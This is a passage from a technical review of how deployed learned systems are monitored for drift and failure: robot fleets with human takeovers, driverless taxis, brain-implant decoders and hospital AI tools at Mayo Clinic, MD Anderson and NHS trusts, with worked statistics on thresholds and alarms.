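$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the recordings and $P^*(c)$ the share it should have in training. Takeovers always get half of the total. The 15 robot steps before each takeover get nothing, because the operator needed about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong. With illustrative shares for the recordings, the weights are:

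| Type of step | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human demonstrations | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Human takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 60% | 25% | 0.42 |

Liu and colleagues compared the policies after three rounds on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best earlier methods. The share of takeovers also fell from round to round, but each task had only one operator, so the decline could partly reflect that person's growing trust in the robot.

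Storage rules also affect what a monitor can detect later. In simulation, Sirius worked at least as well with 500 stored attempts as with the full set of 1,600 to 3,000, provided it discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. This rule is sensible for training, but it deletes the record of normal operation that a drift monitor would need as its reference. An operator should keep at least summary statistics from the discarded attempts.

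### Thresholds that follow the takeover rate

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sirius-Fleet, which alerts a person only when it predicts trouble, so they can supervise a fleet without watching each robot constantly. A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop, generates several possible futures from the latest camera images. One detector checks whether these futures resemble the moments before past takeovers, and another measures how far they are from familiar situations. If either raises an alarm, the person starts watching and decides whether to intervene.

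The alarm threshold for unfamiliar situations depends on how well the robot is doing at each task. It is a percentile $\theta$ of the distances seen in earlier data:

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2u},$$

where $u$ is the share of steps that the robot completed on its own. The published equation has the takeover share in place of $u$, but only the robot's own share fits the accompanying graph and the stated aim of relaxing the threshold as performance improves. With $u$ at 50%, the threshold is at about the 92nd percentile, so roughly 8% of the earlier situations would trigger an alarm. With no takeovers at all, this falls to about 5.5%.

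Under such a rule, missed failures can lead to more missed failures. In later rounds, people watch only after an alarm, so a missed failure leads to no takeover. The system then counts the attempt as one the robot handled alone and may relax the threshold further. The formula limits the damage by capping $\theta$ at 94.5, but the takeover rate could still fall while failures rise. An operator can check for this by having someone watch a random sample of attempts that triggered no alarm.

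Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of 100 attempts per task, with full supervision in the first round and requests for help in the next two. The policy's success rate without help rose by 13% on 12 simulated tasks and by 45% on 10 real ones. With help, it exceeded 95% in both settings. Five operators took part. The team considers the system best suited to slow tasks in which a person has time to correct a mistake.

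*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares the robot's whole attempt so far with human demonstrations. Its detector lines up the policy's internal activations with those from each demonstration and scores the attempt by its distance from the closest match. The alarm threshold is the $1-\delta$ percentile of the scores from successful attempts. If $\delta$ is 5%, about one successful attempt in 20 triggers a false alarm.

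The published rule for adjusting $\delta$ lowers it after the detector misses a failure and raises it after a false alarm. Given the threshold definition above, this would make the detector less sensitive after every miss, so the description probably reverses the two directions. For the evaluation, the team set the threshold using 30 attempts and kept it fixed for the next 30.

An alarm puts the robot in a queue for the next free operator. If necessary, the robot first moves back to an earlier position, and a person restores the scene, for example by picking up a fallen mug. The corrected attempt then becomes training data. After two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's takeover rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius on the same four tasks. But ARMADA started from a higher rate because moving back and starting again takes extra human work.

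The takeover rate also determines how many robots one person can supervise. If each robot needs help 30% of the time, one operator can serve at most three robots. At 10%, the limit is ten. In practice both limits are lower because several robots may need help at once. A rise in the rate can therefore leave robots waiting for help well before it causes visible failures.

Yu and colleagues report that the detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over the four tasks. They calculated accuracy as the mean of two percentages, the failures correctly classified and the successes correctly classified. In a more detailed comparison, accuracy was 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug. Even with perfect accuracy on the other two tasks, the average would be no higher than 93.7%, so the figures may come from different runs. On the mug task, the detector missed about 22% of failures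 and raised a false alarm in about 18% of successes. Some false alarms came from slow but successful grasps.

### What a takeover measures

People who take over from a robot don't always improve on what it was doing. In an experiment described in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised simulated ones and tended to take over when progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a fully trained reference policy. A takeover is therefore evidence of a problem, but it is a poor substitute for a ground-truth label.

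The rate also depends on the operator. A cautious new operator could raise it from 10% to 15% with no change in the robot. *Training in Deployment* (2026) reports that takeovers declined as a policy learned to insert a screwdriver bit. It interprets the decline as a lighter workload for the supervisor, not as a separate measure of the robot's autonomy. Randomly rotating operators between robots would help separate differences between operators from differences between robots.

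A more rigid definition of an intervention leaves less to judgement. *Habilis-β* (2026) has robots repeat a task continuously, typically for an hour, and counts an intervention when the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts the run. This makes results easier to compare between months, but it can miss a robot that becomes clumsier and still finishes in time.

Sirius, Sirius-Fleet and ARMADA used takeovers to measure improvement over a few rounds of retraining. Their results don't show how quickly a rising takeover rate would reveal a worn gripper or a displaced camera. Testing that would require leaving the policy unchanged while the hardware aged.

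### Fleets that keep retraining

Newer systems need fewer human corrections. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Learning while Deploying*, 2026) trained one policy on the combined experience of 16 two-armed robots, including successes, failures and occasional human takeovers. The policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, typically after a few hours of additional robot time.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that trains on data from 96 robots, with no new human corrections after the initial training. People only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot. It then trains more often on what those robots did next. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured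 over 120 attempts on two robots that had not supplied training data.

During that run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. If all 96 robots were running, each had a fault about every 35 hours on average and lost about 27 minutes to it. The fleet would have about 65 faults a day, as many as a single robot would have in about three months. A general rise in faults can therefore be detected quickly in a large fleet, although the average could still hide one robot with unusually many faults.

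Constant retraining makes hardware wear harder to see, because the success rate may stay level if the policy improves while the hardware wears. To detect the wear, an operator has to run an old, unchanged version of the policy from time to time, as in AutoEval.

Retraining can also do harm. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a humanoid robot that had learned to restock crisps performed worse after a second round of training on its own attempts. These attempts probably crowded out the human demonstrations, which covered a wider range of situations. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) tests each update before adopting it. One update raised success from 35% to 70% in 20 test attempts, and the system rejected another. On a task where the system had postponed updating, a forced update without the check succeeded 20% of the time, compared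 with 40% for the existing policy.

### Driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi can become less safe because its software changes, which happens every few weeks or months, or because roadworks, weather and traffic change around it. Operators and regulators mainly track crashes, injuries and traffic violations. During testing in California, companies have also reported disengagements, when the automated system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. Like takeovers in a robot fleet, disengagements are an imperfect measure because they also depend on the driver's caution and the choice of route.

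Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates per million miles alongside estimates for human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, analysed 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. The total also combines miles driven under many software releases.

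Rare events take a long time to show whether a release is safe. Suppose a fleet averages one serious crash per two million miles and drives four million miles before the next update. If the risk stays the same, it will have two crashes on average, and an alarm set at five or more will go off about 5% of the time. If the new release doubles the risk, the alarm will still go off only 37% of the time. Operators therefore also need to track more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses.

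The public figures are counts of outcomes, and no operator appears to publish drift statistics, such as how far recent camera images differ from the training data or how error rates changed after each release. Outsiders can see whether a fleet is crashing more or less often, but usually not why.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta was filmed driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. In a recall for a software fault like this one, the company sends the cars an update, and they can stay on the road.

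The district reported more passes after Waymo changed the software, and in January 2026 a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, began its own investigation. A monitor based on crashes would have missed the problem because the cars had not hit anyone. The bus cameras supplied direct labels, independent of the company, for both the original fault and the attempted repair. But the cameras could not show whether the fault was drift, a defect in a new release or a weakness that had always existed.

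### Why brain implants need recalibration

An implanted brain-computer interface is both a learned controller and a medical device. In the systems described here, electrodes in the brain's movement areas record nerve cell activity, and a model called a decoder turns it into cursor movements, letters or words. The user sees the result and reacts, so the decoder's output affects its next input, as a robot controller's does.

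Recordings from a brain implant change from day to day. Electrodes shift slightly and may pick up different cells. Over months, scar tissue and electrode damage can weaken the signal. The user's attention, fatigue and way of imagining a movement also vary. A weaker overall signal is covariate shift. Concept drift occurs when the same activity accompanies a different intended movement than before, so a decoder trained last month will predict the wrong movement.

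The ground-truth label is the user's intention, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually get labels by asking the user to aim at targets on a screen or to copy a sentence. The user can't use the device for anything else while doing this.

Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) developed a score called MINDFUL to show when recalibration is needed, in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*. It compares the distribution of recent neural activity with a reference period in which the decoder worked well, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

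$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. If a single signal is normally distributed and its average shifts while its spread stays the same, the result is half the square of that shift, measured in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5, and a shift of two gives 2.

The team analysed recordings from two people with paralysis who controlled a cursor with fixed decoders, one over 142 days and the other over 28. The score correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 for the first person and 0.72 for the second. It uses no labels, so it can't detect a change in what the neural activity means if the distribution of that activity stays the same. Such an undetected change is less likely in a closed loop, because a user whose cursor goes the wrong way will usually try to correct it, which alters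 the activity. Two people are too few to establish an alarm threshold for everyone.

### Decoders that recalibrate themselves

Automatic recalibration has to guess the missing labels. PRI-T, which Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2023) describe in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor BCIs*, uses a statistical model to infer the user's most likely target at each moment from the cursor's path. If the cursor veers left, turns back and settles on an icon, the user was probably aiming at the icon all along. PRI-T then retrains the decoder on the inferred targets.

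PRI-T outperformed earlier methods in simulations of two months of use and in tests with one person over a month. In five years of recordings, methods that only transformed new neural activity to match the old distribution failed over long periods, while methods that inferred targets continued to work. The theory of label-free monitoring would predict this if the relation between activity and intention had changed, since matching the inputs doesn't restore that relation.

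When a brain implant is used to write text, a language model can supply the labels for retraining the decoder. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested a method called CORP with one person who wrote by imagining handwriting. If the decoder produces "I wamt some water", a language model changes "wamt" to "want", and the decoder retrains with the corrected sentence as the label. Over 403 days, accuracy averaged 93.84% without separate calibration sessions. The method works only while most of the text is good enough to correct. The language model could also replace an unusual name with a common word, and the decoder would then retrain on the mistake.

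Speech implants have reached higher accuracy. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 256-electrode implant in a 45-year-old man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). On the first day of use, the system decoded 99.6% of words correctly from a 50-word vocabulary. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it maintained 97.5% accuracy over 8.4 months while the team continued to update the decoder. He used it for more than 248 hours of conversation.

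A 2025 follow-up, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control*, reports that the participant used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers having to operate it. In formal tests, he tried to say words shown on a screen, so the team had true labels to check the decoder against, which ordinary conversation doesn't provide. The decoder got more than 99% of the words right. At home he rated the decoded sentences himself, which gave the team a second check between tests.

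## Case reports of monitoring in hospitals

The man with the speech implant could tell immediately whether the decoder had got a sentence right. Hospital staff can rarely check a model that scores thousands of patients as quickly, so the monitoring systems they have described rely mostly on proxy signals. Most of these accounts come from the teams that built the systems. They cover problems that experiments leave out, such as broken database connections and staff shortages.

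### Control Tower at Mayo Clinic

Since 2018, Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has used a model called Control Tower to find hospital patients who may need palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the data science team monitors it. The model uses 126 features, such as laboratory values, vital signs and medical history, and staff at two hospitals see its scores. It ran about 80,000 times a day on average.

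The monitor stores the features and scores as they pass through the model's data pipeline. The team spent six months building a web application that displays them on five screens:

| Screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Risk scores | Each day's distribution for the past two weeks, compared with the training data |
| Features | The same comparison for each feature, with its importance to the model |
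| Feature history | Each feature since deployment, marked red if it has drifted significantly |
| Missing values | How often each feature has been missing since deployment |
| Volume | The number of predictions per day |

Four team members took turns monitoring the model, each for a month. They checked the screens on Mondays, to find anything that had gone wrong over the weekend, and on Thursdays, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if there were no problems.

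The team still had to judge which changes mattered. About six of the 126 features would turn red by chance at the team's 5% threshold, even if nothing had changed. The importance ranking helped, since drift in a feature the model hardly uses can usually wait. But one analyst might ignore a 5% shift that another wanted to fix immediately, so the team discussed such shifts by email.

Faust lists 14 problems from August 2019 to May 2023. Nearly all were faults in the surrounding computer systems, such as a database that stopped responding during its nightly update or a server that restarted without warning. The list comes from emails with IT staff, so it probably overrepresents problems of this kind.

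In one log entry about drift, the monitor showed a gradual fall in the number of blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The laboratory had adopted a new test code that was not in the training data, and the team solved the problem by linking the new code to the old feature. Automatic retraining could have made things worse by teaching the model to work without results that the hospital still had. According to the log, the repair also shifted the model's scores, so a team that monitors drift should record its own repairs.

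Control Tower's monitor has no ground-truth labels, so it can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The team had meant to record which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Even with these labels, the results would have been hard to interpret, because staff use the scores to decide whom to see, and a high score can cause the consultation it predicts.

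The missing labels also make a slow trend in the scores hard to assess. Faust reports that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day over two years and calls this functionally small. If the figure means percentage points, the average rose by about 3.7 points, which is considerable for a model that gives most patients a probability near zero. If it means a relative increase, the average rose by only about 4% of its original value. Either way, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether more patients needed palliative care.

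Some of the model's limits came from the hospital's computers and staffing. The team had designed Control Tower to update a patient's score whenever new laboratory results arrived, but this overloaded the system, so the team switched to updates every four hours. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Mayo put some IT staff on leave, and faults that had taken a day to fix could take a week.

The team used four colours to show clinical staff the state of the model. Blue meant that everything was working, and green meant that the layout had changed slightly. Yellow meant that performance might be worse, for instance because scores were a day old, and staff could decide whether to use them. Red meant that staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it, though this does not imply that the team had the authority to switch it off.

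The palliative-care team was still using Control Tower as of July 2023. In 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* reported that Mayo and an outside company had developed another tool for the same purpose.

### Radiology at Mayo, Stanford and Unilabs

Mayo's radiology department has 17 algorithms of its own in use, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure them or process images. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe checks on three timescales:

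| How often | What the team checks | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, high memory use and errors reported by users | IT staff, through automatic emails and support tickets |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, and changes in scanners, settings and patients | The algorithm team, department leaders and the clinicians who asked for the algorithm |
| Yearly | All of these data, plus feedback from users | The algorithm team and a steering committee |

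The number of runs was one of the most useful signals. It suddenly dropped to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans, had stopped receiving scans because their description in the image files had changed. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving scans because of a change to the computer system. The team repaired the routing for the brain algorithm. It retired the prostate algorithm because a suitable alternative was already in use.

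A detector that compares new images with old ones could have missed both faults, because there were no new images. But weekly run counts are less useful for rarely used algorithms. The two algorithms that failed usually ran about 30 times a week, so a week with no runs was very unlikely to be chance. Three others average only three or four runs a week and, if runs are independent, would have none in 2% to 5% of weeks by chance.

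A rise in use can be a sign of user error. Radiologists can accept, reject or send back the results of some algorithms, and one week the number of these responses rose sharply for an algorithm that measures body composition. A new user had been responding to its results by mistake while looking for those of another algorithm. The team improved its training materials.

An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck crashed more often through much of 2024, but each case looked different to the staff investigating it. When Cook and colleagues pooled the cases in the yearly review, they found that many came from a new type of CT scanner. The large images and thin slices that this scanner often produced were the cause, rather than the scanner itself.

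These images could occupy the computer for over an hour before the algorithm crashed. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries without the algorithm and 19 minutes when they started from its output. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a replacement. Since the failure rate had been rising for months, a weekly breakdown by scanner might have revealed the cause sooner.

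For three algorithms, the team also stores the outlines that specialists have corrected, so routine work produces ground-truth labels with little extra effort. The team compares each original outline with its corrected version using the Dice coefficient, which is twice their overlap divided by the sum of their sizes, and checks whether the score depends on scanner settings.

Stanford Health Care's monitoring programme covers AI across the organisation, including radiology. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact. Integrity covers crashes and the side effects of changes to other software. Performance is whether the model remains accurate as medical practice changes, and impact is whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when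 to review it, who must act and how.

One tool with such a plan identifies patients who may have peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, staff ask these patients about symptoms and refer them to a vascular clinic if appropriate. Checking accuracy alone would not show whether those referrals happen, which is a reason to also monitor the tool's effect on the clinic's work.

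Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, uses 15 AI tools and monitors their technical performance and the stability of each algorithm, as well as how clinicians respond to the output, according to *How to monitor AI in radiology* by deepc, which sells a platform for radiology AI. Geraldine Dean, Unilabs' clinical lead for AI, described the programme in a March 2026 webinar hosted by deepc.

All three programmes check both the software and the model, but they judge the model's value differently. Mayo counts how often people use an algorithm and asks them about it once a year, Unilabs studies how readers respond to the output, and Stanford also asks whether patients and clinicians still benefit. These measures can give different results, since doctors may use an algorithm every day without any benefit to patients.

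Mayo's radiology team also built its own algorithms, so it can change one that fails, while a hospital that buys its AI may have to ask the manufacturer to make the change.

More people need the monitoring results as the number of models grows. Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes a dashboard with expandable summaries and a separate page for each model. Its designers found it challenging to help teams across the health system track and respond to problems.

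### Coping with a 30-day wait for labels

At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, a model predicts whether a patient with breast, prostate or a related cancer will visit the emergency department within 30 days. It takes the full 30 days to confirm that a patient did not visit. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates leading indicators, available around the time of a prediction, from lagging indicators, which require the outcome.

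| Indicator | Type | How the team measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | Leading | Weekly count |
| Drift in the inputs | Leading | Population stability index, missing values |
| Drift in the predictions | Leading | Average predicted risk |
| Frequency of emergency visits | Lagging | Share of predictions followed by a visit |
| Ranking of patients | Lagging | AUROC, overall and by group |
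| Calibration | Lagging | Brier score |

The population stability index, or PSI, divides a feature's values into bands. If $p_b$ is the share of the training data in band $b$ and $q_b$ the share of recent data, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}.$$

The population stability index is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the training data and recent data. The same divergence is used to monitor brain implants. Suppose a laboratory result was available for 95% of patients in the training data but only 80% of recent ones. The index for that result's availability would be about 0.23. A common rule of thumb treats values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and higher values as a major one.

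George and colleagues ran the model silently on live data for 77 days. For two weeks, the number of predictions fell sharply and the PSI jumped, because the connection to the hospital's records had failed. The team found and fixed the fault without waiting for outcomes.

An automatic alert also went out if the AUROC fell by 0.10, either overall or for any group defined by sex, race, ethnicity or cancer type. If the model broke a performance standard for two weeks in a row, the team would investigate and might retrain it. If the model failed completely on the first day of a week, that week's outcomes would be complete after 37 days and the next week's after 44, so the two-week rule could not trigger an investigation until more than six weeks after the failure.

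Leading indicators shorten this delay only for problems that alter the inputs or predictions, such as a broken data feed.

The overall AUROC was 0.80 in the test data and averaged 0.76 during the silent run. George and colleagues suggest that a fall in emergency visits, which followed 8.8% of predictions in the test data and 7.0% in the live data, may have contributed. But a change in prevalence alone does not affect the AUROC. If the drop in AUROC was more than chance, the types of patients who came to the emergency department, or the data about them, must also have changed.

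The results for individual groups were less stable. The study's summary gives an AUROC range of 0.74 to 0.82 during the silent run, but its detailed results include 0.73 for breast cancer and 0.71 for Hispanic patients. The figure for Hispanic patients had been 0.81 in the test data, so it fell by about as much as the alert rule allowed.

Weekly figures for such a group are very noisy. The live data contained 1,902 predictions for Hispanic patients, or about 173 a week. If 7% were followed by an emergency visit, there would be about 12 visits a week. By a standard approximation, the measured AUROC would then fall at least 0.10 below its true value by chance in about one week in ten. Repeated predictions for the same patient would add more noise.

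George and colleagues also required each group's AUROC to be at least 80% of every other group's. This rule is lenient because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the best group's AUROC were 0.80, another group's could be as low as 0.64, and the model's advantage over guessing would be less than half as large for that group.

The team concluded from the Brier score that calibration had held up. But this score, where lower is better, tends to improve when outcomes become rarer. A model that gave every patient the average risk would have scored 0.081 at the test data's rate of visits and 0.065 at the live rate. Calibration or ranking ability could therefore have worsened while the Brier score stayed steady.

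### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a monitor for AI that a hospital has bought and can't inspect. The team installed it at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in the UK, to monitor two commercial products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. "Federated" means that each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results. Some of the team are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

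The test was a retrospective simulation. The team ran X-rays from before September 2024 through both products, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. The results took 20 seconds on average to reach the dashboard. FAMOS monitored the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers agreed with those outputs.

To monitor the images, FAMOS uses a neural network from Microsoft that turns each X-ray into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then reduces the list to 27 numbers that retain 88% of the variation. If $z$ is the resulting list for one X-ray, $\bar z$ the average list and $S$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, Hotelling's T-squared is

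$$T^2 = (z-\bar z)^\top S^{-1}(z-\bar z).$$

For two uncorrelated numbers, each measured in standard deviations from its average, $T^2$ is the sum of their squares. An X-ray that is three standard deviations from average on the first number and one on the second gets a score of 9 + 1 = 10. With 27 numbers, the average score is about 27.

The team set the threshold at 53.3, and 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) exceeded it. They chose the threshold by repeatedly resampling the same 898 X-rays, finding the score that a tenth of each sample exceeded, and taking a value near the top of those scores. Just under 10% of the X-rays would therefore exceed it whatever their quality, so the 78 outliers are not evidence that anything was wrong with the images.

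The team reports that 90% of the 78 outliers had real quality problems, but its breakdown covers only 66 of them (85%). Of these, 43 showed poor patient positioning, 16 showed implants or medical devices and 12 had image artefacts, with some images in more than one category. Retaking the X-ray could correct poor positioning, but a pacemaker would still appear in the new image. The team did not report how many of the other 820 X-rays had similar problems, so the monitor's sensitivity is unknown.

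To detect drift as well as single odd images, a hospital would have to fix the average, covariance and threshold in advance, then track the share of new X-rays that exceed the threshold.

For the outputs, FAMOS uses a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart for each type of finding. A regression on early cases estimates the probability $p$ that the product will report the finding in a patient of a given age and sex. The chart then looks for a doubling of the odds. After each X-ray, it adds

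$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p}\ \text{ if the product reports the finding, and }\ \ln\frac{1}{1+p}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Suppose a product normally reports a hardened aorta in 20% of elderly patients and 2% of young ones. A positive report adds 0.51 to the score for an elderly patient and 0.67 for a young one, in whom it is less expected. A negative report subtracts 0.18 for an elderly patient and 0.02 for a young one. This adjustment keeps an influx of elderly patients from being mistaken for a change in the product, but it accounts only for age and sex. A second chart is designed to detect a halving of the odds of a positive report.

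Most findings were stable, but four charts raised an alarm. One product reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected, and two changes in the aorta less often. The other product reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. The team set each chart's limit to give a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. With two charts per finding, 40 findings across the two products would produce four false alarms on average. The alarms may therefore be due to chance, and there were no confirmed diagnoses to check them against.

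These results come from only one trust because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the other trust's data were gone by the time the team tried to extract them. The team recommends keeping such data for longer and archiving them automatically. A hospital investigating a missed cancer a year later would need the same records.

The third part of FAMOS tracks agreement between people and AI by having human readers accept or reject the product's output. Readers could accept an output only if they agreed with everything the product reported. At each trust, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Fang and colleagues' Ensemble Monitoring Model instead compares a product with five other neural networks.

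At one trust, agreement started at about 72% and showed no consistent trend. At the other, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session, raising the expected agreement rate from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02). This could reflect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, or the readers could have learned when the product was right. The team could not tell which without confirmed diagnoses.

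At the trust where overall agreement rose, it rose for one reader and fell for another, and none of the four readers crossed the limits on their individual charts. The statistical model allowed readers to start at different levels but assumed the same trend for all, which probably makes the overall increase look more certain than it was.

The two trusts are also hard to compare because agreement stayed level among readers who were mostly experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, but rose among senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around their normal duties. A hospital could test for automation bias more directly by including some X-rays with known diagnoses on which the AI is wrong and checking whether readers accept more of these errors over time.

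FAMOS therefore showed that one platform can collect all three kinds of signal at two trusts. The team did not test any corrective action, so the study can't show whether investigating the alarms would have improved the AI or prevented harm.

### When no radiologist reads the X-ray

Hospitals can measure an AI's agreement with human readers only if someone still reads the images. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a system that would report normal X-rays by itself and send the rest to radiologists. They say that UK radiation rules currently prohibit this because a human must sign every report. Radiology departments normally check quality by looking for discrepancies between reports, but this would not work for X-rays that no radiologist had read.

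Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, that the need for monitoring grows when AI works autonomously. Reports of harm are a poor substitute for human readings because, as Nash and colleagues point out, staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal.

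Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month and 1,000 show disease. With 99% sensitivity, the AI wrongly reports ten of these as normal. With 50% specificity, which is within the range that Nash and colleagues cite, it also correctly reports 4,500 healthy chests as normal. Radiologists then audit a random 5% of these 4,510 X-rays, or about 225 a month.

On average, the audit will find one missed case every two months. If the AI's sensitivity drops to 95%, it will miss 50 cases a month and the audit will find an average of 2.5. If the alarm is set to go off when the audit finds three or more missed cases in a month, the monthly chance of a false alarm is about 1.4% and the monthly chance of detecting the decline is about 46%. The hospital would wait about two months on average for an alarm, and the AI would miss around 100 cases in that time. A larger audit would shorten the delay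 but take up more of the time that automation was meant to save.

The calculation assumes that the radiologists make no mistakes. They might also look less carefully if they know that the AI has called an X-ray normal. Mixing the audited X-rays, unmarked, into the ordinary workload would reduce this problem. It would also help with a concern Nash and colleagues raise, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may become worse at recognising normal ones.

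Under the proposal, clinicians could also ask a radiologist to review any X-ray. These reviews could not replace the random sample, because clinicians would probably request them mainly for patients whose symptoms didn't fit the report.

### Costs and benefits

The case reports are good evidence that hospitals can build monitors and that monitors find real faults. They also give some idea of the staff time needed. Two checks a week on Control Tower, at five to ten minutes each, take about 9 to 17 hours a year. The same routine for 17 models would take roughly three to six hours a week. These estimates exclude building the monitor, investigating alarms and repairing faults, which probably take much more time.

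Small hospitals may find monitoring hard to afford. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit organisation, describes some organisations that assign each model a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist, but says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, calls infrastructure, expertise and funding essential. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that ten were not monitoring AI at all, largely because their projects were still at an early stage. Hospitals that publish detailed accounts of their monitoring are therefore unlikely to be typical.

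The reports provide much weaker evidence that monitoring benefits patients. Mayo's radiology team found missing results before radiologists complained, which probably saved time, but it did not measure whether patients did better. Mayo also ran a randomised trial of Control Tower from 2019 to 2022, but that trial tested the model, not the monitor, which was unfinished when recruitment began.

A hospital can measure whether a model improves care. One health system introduced a mortality prediction model to encourage end-of-life planning. Most of the main measures of care did not improve, and the model ranked patients much less accurately than it had in development. The health system withdrew it after 16 months.

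The benefit of monitoring itself is harder to measure because serious faults are rare and each hospital has only a few models. Researchers could introduce the same monitor at many hospitals on randomly chosen dates, record faults at all of them independently of the monitor, and compare how long faults last and how many patients they affect with and without it.

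## From alarm to intervention: how thresholds are set and tested

Mayo Clinic staff found the new troponin code and linked it to the old one, and the London mammography team raised a decision threshold. Both groups chose their response after seeing the problem. A hospital or robot operator can also decide in advance how large a change must be before somebody acts, and what that person will do. Researchers have mostly tested such rules on stored data or in simulations, which can show that a rule works as designed but can't show whether it protects anyone.

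### Speed, size, cause and impact

The UK regulator's expert group judges drift by these four features. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift, such as population ageing, may take five to ten years, while a new guideline or diagnostic device can cause abrupt drift within days or weeks. They would also investigate an unexpected improvement.

There is no standard unit for the size of drift, which could be measured as a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose treatment would change. The choice matters because drift can have a large effect that some of these measures don't reflect. In London, drift left the AUROC at 0.98 but put the system's recall rate at least seven percentage points above the first readers'.

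Drift can cause legal and ethical harm as well as clinical harm. Drift that barely changes average accuracy may disadvantage one group of patients, which can raise questions under equality and data-protection law.

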